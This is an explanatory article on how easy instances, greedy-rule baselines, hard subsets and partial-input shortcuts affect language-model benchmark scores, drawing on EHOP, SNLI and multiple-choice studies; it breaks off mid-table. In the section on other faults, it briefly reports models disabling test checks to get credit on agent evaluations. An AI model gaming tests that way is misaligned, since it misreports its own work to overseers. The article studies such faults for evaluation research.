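# Easy instances, hard subsets and what a benchmark score says about a language model's ability

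## Benchmark scores and the instances behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply). Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers take the scores as evidence of what the model can do. But a model can get a question right without the ability it is meant to test. The model may guess or follow a crude rule that happens to work on that question. If a benchmark has many such questions, a high score is weak evidence of the ability. One remedy is to drop these questions and score models on the harder ones, but this relies on several assumptions, each of which can be wrong.

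### What a score consists of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the word problems briefly, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer. Nobody observes the reasoning directly, so readers infer it from the matches. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports such an inference. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for mostly reporting benchmark results as if they were the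 same thing as capabilities.

Each question, puzzle or task in a benchmark is an instance (called an item in test theory). Evaluators most often report the whole-set score, which is the share of all instances that a model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, points out that evaluators can use this score to measure how well the model does on these particular instances or to estimate how well it would do on the larger population of similar ones. In both uses, every instance counts the same, so a question that a model could get right by guessing adds as much to the score as one that takes a specialist an hour.

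A score means little until one knows what a solver without the ability under test would get. A trivial strategy is any procedure that gets instances right without that ability, such as guessing, reading only part of the question or, on some benchmarks, doing nothing. A baseline is the score that a stated trivial strategy gets on the same instances. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends baselines for a similar reason, so that evaluators can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor, though its example of a baseline is human performance.

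The simplest baseline is guessing, which scores 25% on questions with four answer options, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, has four options per question, and Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, reports that people without special training scored 34.5% on it. Suppose that each of them either knew an answer or guessed blindly, and let k be the share they knew. Their expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 34.5% puts k at about 12.7%. MMLU-Pro, a later version, has ten options instead of four to reduce the effect of guessing. With ten options, people who knew 12.7% of the answers would be expected to score about 21%.

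### Greedy strategies and NP-hard problems

Unlike a guesser, a fixed rule gets the same questions right on every attempt, so those particular instances can be called easy. The clearest examples of such rules are greedy strategies, which take the locally best step each time and never revisit earlier steps.

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pick the items with the greatest total value that the knapsack can carry. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) uses a greedy rule as a baseline. The rule goes through the items in descending order of value per unit of weight and packs each one that still fits. Suppose there are three items, one weighing 6 kg and worth 12, one weighing 5 kg and worth 9, and one weighing 5 kg and worth 8. If the knapsack holds 11 kg, the rule solves the instance by packing the 6 kg item and the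 more valuable 5 kg item, for the highest possible total of 21. Reducing the capacity by just 1 kg makes the rule fail, because it still packs the 6 kg item first and then has no room for another, which gives a total of 12 when the two 5 kg items would give 17.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it quickly, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. Nobody knows of such a method, and computer scientists generally assume that any algorithm for an NP-hard problem takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the input in the worst case. For example, a solver that tries every packing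 must check 8 packings for three items and almost 17 million for 24.

Complexity theory rests entirely on worst-case analysis, as *Computational Complexity for Physicists* explains, and an algorithm may need exponential time only on a few pathological instances. The simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising under linear constraints, takes exponential time in the worst case, but people still use it on very large problems because such instances apparently do not turn up in practice. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) acknowledges that some or even most instances of NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are also in NP) may be very easy in practice. A benchmark designer who generates random instances of an NP-hard problem may therefore end up with a set that is mostly easy.

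An instance is hard or easy only relative to an algorithm or a set of algorithms, as *The Gn,m Phase Transition is Not Hard for the Hamiltonian Cycle Problem* (2011) notes before reporting any measurements. The greedy rule fails on the 10 kg knapsack above, but a child could solve it on paper by trying all eight packings. Calling an instance easy is therefore incomplete without naming the strategy that solves it.

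### How easy instances inflate a score

Once there is a named strategy, the arithmetic is short. Let g be the share of the benchmark's instances that the trivial strategy solves. Then for any model:

score = g × (accuracy on the instances the trivial strategy solves) + (1 − g) × (accuracy on the rest)

Suppose g is 0.75. This value is realistic, since the greedy rule above found the best packing in 75.3% of the random knapsack instances that Duchnowski and colleagues generated. The four solvers below all get the same score on the whole set.

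| Solver | Accuracy on the easy 75% | Accuracy on the other 25% | Whole-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the greedy rule and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Has real ability, somewhat worse on the rest | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Has real ability, equally good everywhere | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Solves all of the rest, slips on easy instances | 67% | 100% | 75% |

The last row describes an unusual solver, but the score doesn't rule it out. A whole-set score of 75% is compatible with any accuracy on the remaining instances, from 0% to 100%. A higher score sets a minimum, because even a model that gets every easy instance right must earn the points above g on the remaining instances. Its accuracy on them is therefore at least (score − g)/(1 − g), which is 60% for a score of 90%. This is a good reason to publish the baseline beside the score, since a reader who has both can calculate the minimum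 without a new experiment.

Rearranging the formula shows that the whole-set score exceeds the accuracy on the rest by g times the gap between the two accuracies. Easy instances therefore inflate the score only if the model does better on them than on the rest. For the solver that only applies the greedy rule, the excess is the full 75 points. For the solver with 80% and 60%, it is 15 points. For the one that is equally good everywhere, it is zero, even though three quarters of the instances are still easy.

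Easy instances also narrow the gap between models' scores. If 75% of a benchmark's instances are easy and two models solve all of them, but one solves 20% of the rest and the other solves 60%, their overall scores are 80% and 90%. The 40-point gap on the harder instances shrinks to 10 points overall, which can be hard to distinguish from chance on a small benchmark.

### The argument for hard subsets

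A hard subset is the set of instances left after somebody has removed those that a stated procedure counts as easy. The argument for using one has four premises:

1. A trivial strategy solves some of the benchmark's instances.
2. Models get those instances right more often than they get the rest right.
3. The whole-set score therefore overstates the models' ability.
4. A subset without those instances measures the ability properly.

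It is tempting to accept or reject these as a package. They are separate claims, and they need separate evidence.

Whether a trivial strategy solves much of a benchmark is an empirical question. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each, whose writers tried to make them impossible to look up. According to Wolfe, skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average, got 34% right, only nine points above guessing. Searching without expertise is evidently a poor strategy for GPQA. Some other shortcut might still work, since a low baseline is evidence only against the strategy that was tried.

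Even if a greedy rule solves much of a benchmark, models may do about as well on the rest. Duchnowski and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers), solved 100% of random graph-colouring instances in textbook wording and 98% of a set chosen because the greedy rule fails on it. With so small a gap, the greedy-solvable instances could hardly have inflated the overall score. A larger gap need not show that a model is using the greedy rule. A solver that searches properly also gets the greedy-solvable instances right, and if those instances happen to be smaller, it will do better on them for that reason alone.

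Whether the score overstates the model's ability depends on which ability is meant, and without an agreed definition there is no fact about whether the score is too high. A warehouse manager whose daily loads resemble the benchmark's random instances wants to know how often the model packs a typical load well, and the whole-set score is the right number for that purpose. The same score is misleading as evidence that the model can search through combinations and give up an attractive first choice. Benchmark designers do not always settle which ability they mean. Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon to be measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested.

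The last premise does not follow from the others, though it sounds as if it does, which is perhaps why it gets the least scrutiny. Even if a whole-set score is inflated, deleting instances may not fix it. The remaining instances may be too few to tell models apart, or they may be hard because of confusing wording or because they need some unrelated skill. A second crude rule may also solve many of them. Removing the instances that one strategy solves guarantees only that the strategy cannot solve the rest.

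### Other ways a score can mislead

Three other faults often come up in the same discussions, and deleting easy instances fixes none of them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair problems, has had all three.

Leakage, or contamination, means that test material was in the model's training data, so the model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. A wrong key is a mistaken reference answer or grading test. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Cheating the grader means exploiting a gap in the scoring system to get credit without doing the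 task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report finding this in the logs of a US government testing centre, where models had disabled the checks in tests that their code had to pass.

An easy instance can have none of these faults. The model may never have seen it, the answer key may be correct, and the model may have followed the rules and answered correctly. The only mistake is to infer the ability from that answer. The faults also push scores in different directions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, models tended to score higher on questions that appear online and lower on badly written ones, so a benchmark with both defects can produce a believable score.

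## Instances that a greedy rule already solves

Changing a knapsack's capacity by one kilogram can decide whether a greedy rule solves it. Suppose one item weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth 7 each. A rule that always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits will start with the 6 kg item. If the capacity is 11 kg, it then adds a 5 kg item and reaches 16, the best possible total. If the capacity is 10 kg, nothing else fits and the total is 9, although the two 5 kg items together would give 14. For a benchmark, how often the rule succeeds over a range of instances matters more than whether it solves any one of them.

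The table shows the results of the value-per-kilogram rule at every whole-number capacity from 5 kg, where the first item fits, to 16 kg, where everything fits. It also shows the results of a cruder greedy rule that packs the lightest item first.

| Capacity | Best value per kg first | Lightest first | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6–9 kg | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 kg | 9 | 14 | 14 |
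| 11–15 kg | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 16 kg | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The value-per-kilogram rule fails only at 10 kg, so it would score 92% on a benchmark of these 12 instances without ever comparing two packings. The cruder lightest-first rule would score 25%. But removing every instance that the value-per-kilogram rule solves would leave only the 10 kg knapsack, which the lightest-first rule solves. Both effects, a high score from a simple rule and a filtered subset that a cruder rule can solve, also occur in real data.

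### The EHOP dataset

The most detailed evidence on greedy rules and language models comes from Duchnowski and colleagues' dataset EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems). It covers three NP-hard problems: the knapsack problem, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. Graph colouring requires giving each node of a network a colour so that no two linked nodes share one, using as few colours as possible. The travelling salesman problem requires finding the shortest round trip that visits every city once.

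The first part of the dataset, EHOP-RANDOM, has 150 random instances of each problem, 25 at each of six sizes. The graphs have 4 to 9 nodes, the round trips 4 to 9 cities, and the knapsack instances 4 to 24 items. An exact solver found the best answer to each. A model gets credit only for an optimal answer, so a packing worth 13 when 14 is possible and an overfilled knapsack both count as failures.

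Each instance has a textbook wording and three "costumes", such as a colouring problem presented as inviting friends to birthday parties without any two exes meeting. Each of these four also has an inverted version with changed rules, making eight wordings in total. The figures below are for the textbook wording unless stated otherwise.

Duchnowski and colleagues compared the models with one greedy rule per problem. The knapsack rule picks items with the highest value per kilogram first. The colouring rule takes the nodes in descending order of their number of neighbours and gives each the lowest-numbered colour that none of its neighbours already has. The travelling salesman rule always goes to the nearest unvisited city. All three rules always produce a valid answer, but it may not be the best one.

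The colouring rule solved virtually all graphs with four or five nodes, which leave little room for it to go wrong. It can fail on a chain of six nodes, which needs only two colours, alternating along the chain. The four inner nodes tie for the most neighbours, so the rule may start with the second and fifth and give both colour 1. The third node then gets colour 2, and the fourth needs a third colour because its neighbours already have colours 1 and 2.

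Small size makes the travelling salesman instances easy in a different way. Four cities allow only three different round trips, and nine allow 20,160. If each instance has a single best trip, a solver that picked a round trip at random would be right on about 7% of EHOP-RANDOM, and nearly all of its successes would come from the four- and five-city instances. The nearest-city rule was right on 30.7%.

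The second part, EHOP-HARD, is a hard subset in the sense defined earlier, though its instances are newly generated. Duchnowski and colleagues made random instances in the same way and kept only those on which the greedy rule missed the optimum. They kept 150 each for the knapsack and travelling salesman problems. For colouring they kept 100, all with six to nine nodes, because the rule hardly ever fails on smaller graphs.

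### Scores on the random and the hard instances

The main language-model results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a one-shot chain-of-thought prompt, which shows the model one example solved with written-out reasoning before the new instance. The table also has results for GPT-4o with no example and just an instruction to think step by step, and for two other models, one not trained to reason at length and Qwen3-32B, which can do so but had that mode switched off. In the row for the exact solver, GPT-4o only translates the problem into a computer program, which a commercial optimiser then solves. Each cell gives the percentage of optimal answers, first on EHOP-RANDOM and then on EHOP-HARD.

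| Solver | Colouring | Knapsack | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 98.0 → 0 | 75.3 → 0 | 30.7 → 0 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot chain of thought | 60.0 → 25.0 | 50.0 → 14.7 | 37.3 → 20.7 |
| GPT-4o, step by step, no example | 60.7 → 25.0 | 48.0 → 18.0 | 31.3 → 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one-shot chain of thought | 52.0 → 16.0 | 37.3 → 31.3 | 25.3 → 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, one-shot chain of thought | 54.7 → 30.0 | 36.7 → 11.3 | 27.3 → 17.3 |
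| GPT-4o with an exact solver | 56.0 → 60.0 | 89.3 → 92.0 | 86.0 → 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 → 98.0 | 62.7 → 48.7 | 34.7 → 32.0 |

On the random instances, GPT-4o did worse than the greedy rule at colouring and knapsack and slightly better at the travelling salesman problem. On the hard instances, its score was 35 points lower for both colouring and knapsack and almost 17 points lower for the travelling salesman problem. Llama scored 6.0% on the hard travelling salesman instances, which is about what choosing round trips at random would score if the mix of instance sizes is the same as in EHOP-RANDOM.

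The exact-solver row is the most useful control in the table. GPT-4o read the same instances in the same words, and its accuracy barely changed. The small gains could be due to chance, with only 100 or 150 instances. So the hard instances are no harder to read or to write down formally. The added difficulty for GPT-4o is in searching for the best answer.

### How well GPT-4o did on the easy instances

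Duchnowski and colleagues give scores for the two parts of the dataset, but the argument for hard subsets is about the gap between the easy and the remaining instances within one benchmark. The inflation formula from the previous section gives an estimate of that gap. The greedy rule solves 75.3% of the random knapsack instances. If GPT-4o's accuracy on the other 24.7% is the same as on EHOP-HARD, then

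50.0 = 0.753 × (accuracy on greedy-solvable instances) + 0.247 × 14.7

and its accuracy on the greedy-solvable instances is about 62%.

The estimate assumes that the hard set has the same mix of sizes as the 37 random instances that the greedy rule fails to solve, which may be slightly off. If those 37 are mostly large, GPT-4o probably solved fewer than 14.7% of them, and the estimate would be higher. But even if GPT-4o had solved none of the 37, its accuracy on the rest would be only 66%.

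The first two premises of the argument for hard subsets therefore hold for GPT-4o on knapsack problems. A trivial strategy solves most of the instances, and GPT-4o does much better on those than on the rest. Its score on the whole set is 50.0%, which is 35 points above its accuracy on the hard set.

But an instance that is easy for the rule need not be easy for the model. GPT-4o missed more than a third of the knapsack instances that a few lines of code always solve. The gap was larger for the inverted colouring problem, in which two nodes may share a colour only if they are linked. Duchnowski and colleagues adjusted each graph so that the best answer stayed the same. The greedy rule would solve 98% of these instances after a simple conversion, yet GPT-4o with the one-shot prompt solved 0.7%. The costumes lowered its scores by less, an average of 2 to 9 points depending on the problem. Discarding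 all of these instances as easy would remove the clearest sign in the dataset that GPT-4o depends on familiar wording.

The same calculation does not work for colouring, because the hard set lacks the smallest graphs, but we can still work out the most this could matter. Of the 150 random graphs, 50 have four or five nodes and 100 have six to nine. GPT-4o solved 90 of the 150 (60%), so even if it solved all 50 small ones, it solved at least 40 of the 100 larger ones. On the hard set, which also has 100 graphs of six to nine nodes, it solved 25 (25%). If the hard set is spread evenly over its four sizes, the missing small graphs can explain at most 20 points of the 35-point fall. At least 15 points must then come from something else, presumably whatever makes these graphs difficult for the greedy rule.

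For the travelling salesman problem, the formula gives an accuracy of about 75% on the greedy-solvable instances. This figure is less reliable because the nearest-city rule probably succeeds mostly on small instances. Four or five cities allow so few possible trips that these instances are easy for nearly any method.

### Whether the models follow a greedy strategy

Duchnowski and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as further evidence that the models "primarily follow a greedy strategy". The dataset's project page, *EHOP*, draws a weaker conclusion from an earlier set of results: the random instances may be rather easy, and models struggle once these are filtered out. The scores establish this weaker conclusion, at least for GPT-4o. They are only indirect evidence for the stronger one, which is about how the models arrive at their answers, because an instance with many tempting near-misses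 is hard for almost any method that stops short of a full search.

The worked example in the one-shot prompt used greedy reasoning, so GPT-4o might have copied a method that it would not otherwise have used. The results without an example mostly rule this out, since GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 36 points on colouring and 30 on knapsack. On the travelling salesman problem it fell by less than 7 points, which could be chance, so the example may have contributed there. If the example encouraged greedy reasoning, Llama's knapsack results are odd. Llama solved 10.7% of the hard instances without an example and 31.3% after seeing a greedy one, although the greedy rule solves none of them.

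The types of wrong answer are better evidence of method than the totals. On knapsack, they fit the greedy reading well. Between the random and the hard instances, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were valid but not optimal rose from 35.3% to 68.7%, while the share that broke the rules of the problem rose only from 14.0% to 16.0%. A greedy packer would also produce valid but suboptimal packings on the hard set. So would any solver that stops at the first decent packing it finds, and perhaps the claim needs to mean no more than that.

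GPT-4o's errors on graph colouring, however, are mostly unlike the greedy rule's. The greedy rule always gives a valid colouring, and when it fails it uses too many colours. Only 14% of GPT-4o's answers on the hard graphs were valid colourings with too many colours, while 61% broke the rules, for example by giving two linked nodes the same colour. GPT-4o may have been trying to follow the greedy rule and losing track of the links. But if it loses track that often, those mistakes alone could explain much of the fall in its score.

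The results on the inverted knapsack problem are even harder to explain by a greedy strategy. The task is to choose the least valuable set of items whose total weight reaches a given minimum, and the minimum is set so that the best choice is exactly the items left out of the best packing of the original knapsack. The natural greedy rule is to take the items with the lowest value per kilogram first and stop once they weigh enough. This rule fails on every instance in the hard set (ignoring ties), because the items it leaves are always among those the original greedy rule packs. If they were the best packing, the original rule would have found it too, and the instance would not be in the hard set. Yet GPT-4o, again with a greedy worked example in its prompt, solved 39.3% of the hard instances, compared with 45.3% of the random ones. Duchnowski and colleagues list several possible reasons why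 knapsack behaves differently, including the training data and the way they generated the instances, but have not isolated a cause.

DeepSeek-R1 is clearly not following a greedy rule, even where their scores are similar. It solved 34.7% of the random travelling salesman instances, and the greedy rule solved 30.7%. When the rule fails, it gives a trip that is too long, but every round trip DeepSeek-R1 gave was optimal. In the other 65.3% of cases it gave no usable answer. When Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of its failed attempts across the three problems, 93 had reached the limit on output length before settling on a solution. They describe the model as generating and considering as many candidate solutions as it can and repeatedly checking intermediate results.

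DeepSeek-R1 scored 14 points lower on the hard knapsack instances than on the random ones, even though it was searching. Chance would not easily explain a drop that large. The most likely reason is that instances with a misleading first choice take longer to search, so more attempts reach the length limit before finishing. A solver can therefore do worse where the greedy rule fails without using that rule, which weakens the inference from shared failures. GPT-4o's score fell much more, which still suggests that it was searching less.

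A more direct test of the greedy explanation would count how often GPT-4o's second-best packings are the ones the greedy rule produces. Duchnowski and colleagues based their case for a greedy strategy on accuracy instead, but they used a similar count to test whether models were overlooking the changed rules in the inverted problems. For GPT-4o with the one-shot prompt, only 10% of wrong answers on average would have been right under the ordinary rules, so they rejected that possibility. On present evidence, the greedy explanation is plausible for GPT-4o on ordinary knapsack problems, doubtful on colouring and wrong for DeepSeek-R1.

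### A second simple rule

The greedy rules score zero on EHOP-HARD by construction, so they are useless as baselines there. Duchnowski and colleagues replaced two of them with rules they call weak because those rules had done worse on the random instances. For knapsack, the weak rule packs the highest-value item first, regardless of weight. For colouring, it colours the nodes in random order.

The weak knapsack rule solved 61.3% of the hard instances. This can happen when, for example, a knapsack holds 10 kg and there are two items, one weighing 1 kg and worth 3, the other weighing 10 kg and worth 20. The value-per-kilogram rule packs the small item and then has no room for the large one. The highest-value rule packs the large item, which is the optimal solution. This instance would qualify for the hard set, though it takes very little thought to solve.

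GPT-4o's 14.7% on the same set therefore looks worse than it would beside a baseline of zero. Even DeepSeek-R1, at 48.7%, scored below the weak rule. Inferring real search ability from a high score is also no safer on the hard set than on the random set. By the formula for the minimum in the previous section, a model's score alone guarantees that it solved an instance the highest-value rule cannot solve only if that score is above 61.3%.

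The two knapsack rules work much better together than apart. Running both and keeping the better packing would solve the 75.3% of random instances that the first rule gets right. If the random instances that defeat the first rule resemble the hard set, the second rule would solve 61.3% of the remaining 24.7%. The total would be about 90%, almost the same as GPT-4o achieved with an exact solver.

The weak colouring rule solved 45% of the hard graphs in a single pass. There is almost no distinction between easy and hard graphs here, because every graph has at least one node order for which the rule finds an optimal colouring. Repeating the rule with random node orders and keeping the best result for each graph would eventually solve the whole set, and on graphs this small it would not take long.

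Filtering against one rule therefore leaves instances that may be easy for another. Removing those as well soon leaves too few instances. Filtering against the highest-value rule would leave only 58 of the 150 hard knapsack instances, so each would count for 1.7 percentage points of the score. A third rule, such as lightest first, might solve some of the 58.

### Later benchmarks and newer models

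People still cite EHOP's comparison with greedy rules as evidence about language models in general. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that the greedy rule matches or beats most of the models on all three problems, and concludes that the work supports the view that language models struggle with generalised real-world reasoning. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 had already solved every random colouring instance. The limit on output length, about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), also lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores on the other two problems.

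Later benchmarks of NP-hard problems often include a heuristic (a method that finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best), but they tend to use it differently, as a baseline for scoring answers. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 instances from ten problems, including round trips through 45 to 55 cities. It reports how often a model's answers are valid and how good they are relative to a heuristic's, with invalid answers counting as zero. OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers 91.5% of the time and averaged 76.9% of the heuristic's quality. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 62.1% and 36.2%.

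These figures do not show whether o3 would beat a simple greedy rule. The travelling salesman heuristic applies the nearest-city rule from several starting cities and then improves the trip through repeated local changes, so it is much stronger than EHOP's rule. On the two path-planning problems, o3's valid answers averaged 88% of the heuristic's quality, while GPT-4o's averaged 57%. A plain nearest-city rule would score below 100%, but it is hard to judge o3's 88% without knowing that rule's score.

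The greedy baseline also matters more when a benchmark measures quality. In the example at the start of this section, the greedy rule packed a value of 9 where 14 was possible. EHOP would give that answer no credit, but a quality measure would give it 64%. Over the 10 kg and 11 kg knapsacks together, the rule would score 50% for optimal answers and 82% for quality.

The same results also show how a missing baseline can hide a trivial strategy. The graph-partitioning problem asks for an even split of a network that minimizes the total weight of the links cut. GPT-4o, o3 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B all gave valid answers every time, and they averaged 53.0%, 51.4% and 51.7% of the heuristic's quality. Any even split is valid, and if an arbitrary one scores about 50%, that would explain the similar scores of such different models more naturally than equal skill at partitioning. DeepSeek-V3.1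 in its reasoning mode scored 77.1%, so better answers were possible. A score for random splits would show whether the other models were doing more than dividing the nodes evenly.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, use the same two measures and also take the heuristic as the reference for good answers. They set difficulty levels for training by how often models succeed, so a greedy rule may still solve an instance they label "hard".

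The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 43 optimisation problems at three sizes. The researchers sampled instances from established optimisation libraries, reworded them in everyday language and did not let the models write code or call a solver. The percentages below are the share of answers across all 43 problems that were optimal or close enough to match the solver's.

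| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.6 | 76.8 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 88.2 | 69.1 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard mode | 72.1 | 47.7 | 31.1 |

Results on EHOP's three problems differ widely. Averaged over all 16 model configurations, including weak ones, the share of optimal answers on small instances was 85% for knapsack, 76% for colouring and 21% for the travelling salesman problem. On large instances, the shares were 52%, 55% and 5%. Almost all of the travelling salesman answers were valid round trips that visited every city once, but they were rarely the shortest.

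Jiang and colleagues point out that greedy or short-sighted solutions can break constraints or give poor results. Their main results compare the models with the solver's answers rather than with a greedy rule, so these results don't show how often that happens on their instances. The researchers suggest that some problems stay manageable at larger sizes because a solver can build the answer more directly. One of their examples is bin packing, where items must go into as few containers as possible and 64% of answers were optimal even on large instances. If that explanation is right, a greedy rule should also do well on these problems, and the high scores may need to be discounted in the same way as GPT-4o's knapsack score.

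They also describe how DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on three instances of a delivery problem, in which vans of limited capacity must serve every customer by the shortest total route. On the small instance, it calculated many distances, built routes by linking nearby customers, then reordered stops and compared a two-van plan with a three-van one. On the medium instance, it made two groups that fitted the vans and tried moving a customer between them. On the large one, it grouped customers roughly by area and split a group that was too spread out. Each time it started with a plausible solution and improved it, so it used neither a pure greedy rule nor a full search. It did less improving as the instances grew. Three instances are too few to generalise from, but unlike accuracy figures, they are direct evidence of the model's method.

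So EHOP's result holds for the standard models of 2024, which got much of their score on random instances from those that a greedy rule solves. It is a poor guide to how recent reasoning models perform on small instances, where they find the optimum about 90% of the time across a much wider range of problems. The gap could well return on larger instances, because a model that runs out of room to search has to give the first good solution it has found. This could be tested without new model runs by applying simple greedy rules to the instances of Jiang and colleagues, then comparing each model's score on the instances those rules solve with its score on the rest.

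## Answers reached without doing the whole task

A greedy rule for the knapsack problem reads every weight and value but packs badly. Other trivial strategies ignore part of the instance. A model may answer a multiple-choice question without using the question, or an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a booking system) may pass a task by stopping immediately. Researchers measure how much a solver can get right without part of the instance by withholding that part and scoring the answers it gives from the rest, which is called a partial input.

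### Judging a sentence pair from one sentence

The classic case is natural language inference. Each instance has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the solver must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Doing this properly requires the premise, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test instances in SNLI, a widely used dataset, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which has more varied text, the classifier scored 52% to 54%.

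The cues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. To contradict the caption, they often added a word like "nobody" or "no". For a sentence that might be true, they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made it longer. For one that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

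The problem went beyond SNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used ten datasets to test a model that saw only the hypothesis. On six of them, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy instances, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models that saw both sentences got 86.5% of the whole SNLI test set right, including 93.4% of the easy instances and 72.7% of the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got nearly all of the hard instances wrong. As with the greedy rules, the hard instances may be harder for any method.

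Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the context. They took instances that a hypothesis-only model labelled correctly and edited the context so that the right label changed. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer. Models given both context and hypothesis used the new context, even against strong cues in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data. A high partial-input score therefore shows that a benchmark can be solved without the missing part, but a separate experiment is needed to find out whether a given model solves it that way.

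### Predicting answers from word counts

The models of 2018 had trained on thousands of labelled instances from the same dataset, so they had every chance to learn its quirks. Large language models usually answer a benchmark without such training. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, asked whether newer benchmarks have similar cues and whether language models use them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

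They trained simple classifiers on 19 benchmarks, covering subjects from legal to spatial reasoning. The classifiers mostly used counts of single words and two-word sequences, with measures of readability as an alternative. To compare benchmarks with different numbers of options, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

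A kappa of 0 means a classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and 0.6 to 80%. The best classifier exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of those, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations.

The evidence that language models use these cues is much weaker. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on the instances the classifiers predicted correctly and on the rest. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found moderate evidence of higher accuracy on the predictable instances for four of 11 model families, including OpenAI's and Meta's. They found little or no such evidence for five families, though most of these had only two models in the study. Language models also did no better overall on the benchmarks where word counts predicted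 the answers well. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive and note that the predictable instances may just happen to be easier.

Here the first premise of the argument for hard subsets holds, but the second is doubtful. A classifier trained on a benchmark's answers can find a cue that a language model has never had reason to learn. The language model could still learn the cue if its training data included the benchmark or something like it.

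### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the language model itself on partial input. In 2024, Balepur and two co-authors showed four models only the answer options from three benchmarks and asked them to pick the right one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which runs the same test on legal questions, summarises the results: the models beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and the researchers found no evidence that memorisation was the reason.

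Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 stronger models. They drew 1,000 questions each from ARC (grade-school science questions), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. They prompted the models to use "any strategy necessary".

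All the models scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing scores about 25%. It would get about that score if it identified the correct answer to 41% of the questions and guessed on the rest.

Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the full question (Balepur and colleagues give both 25 and 27), but in only 15 when they had just the answer choices. The table shows the choices-only accuracy of six of the models, in per cent.

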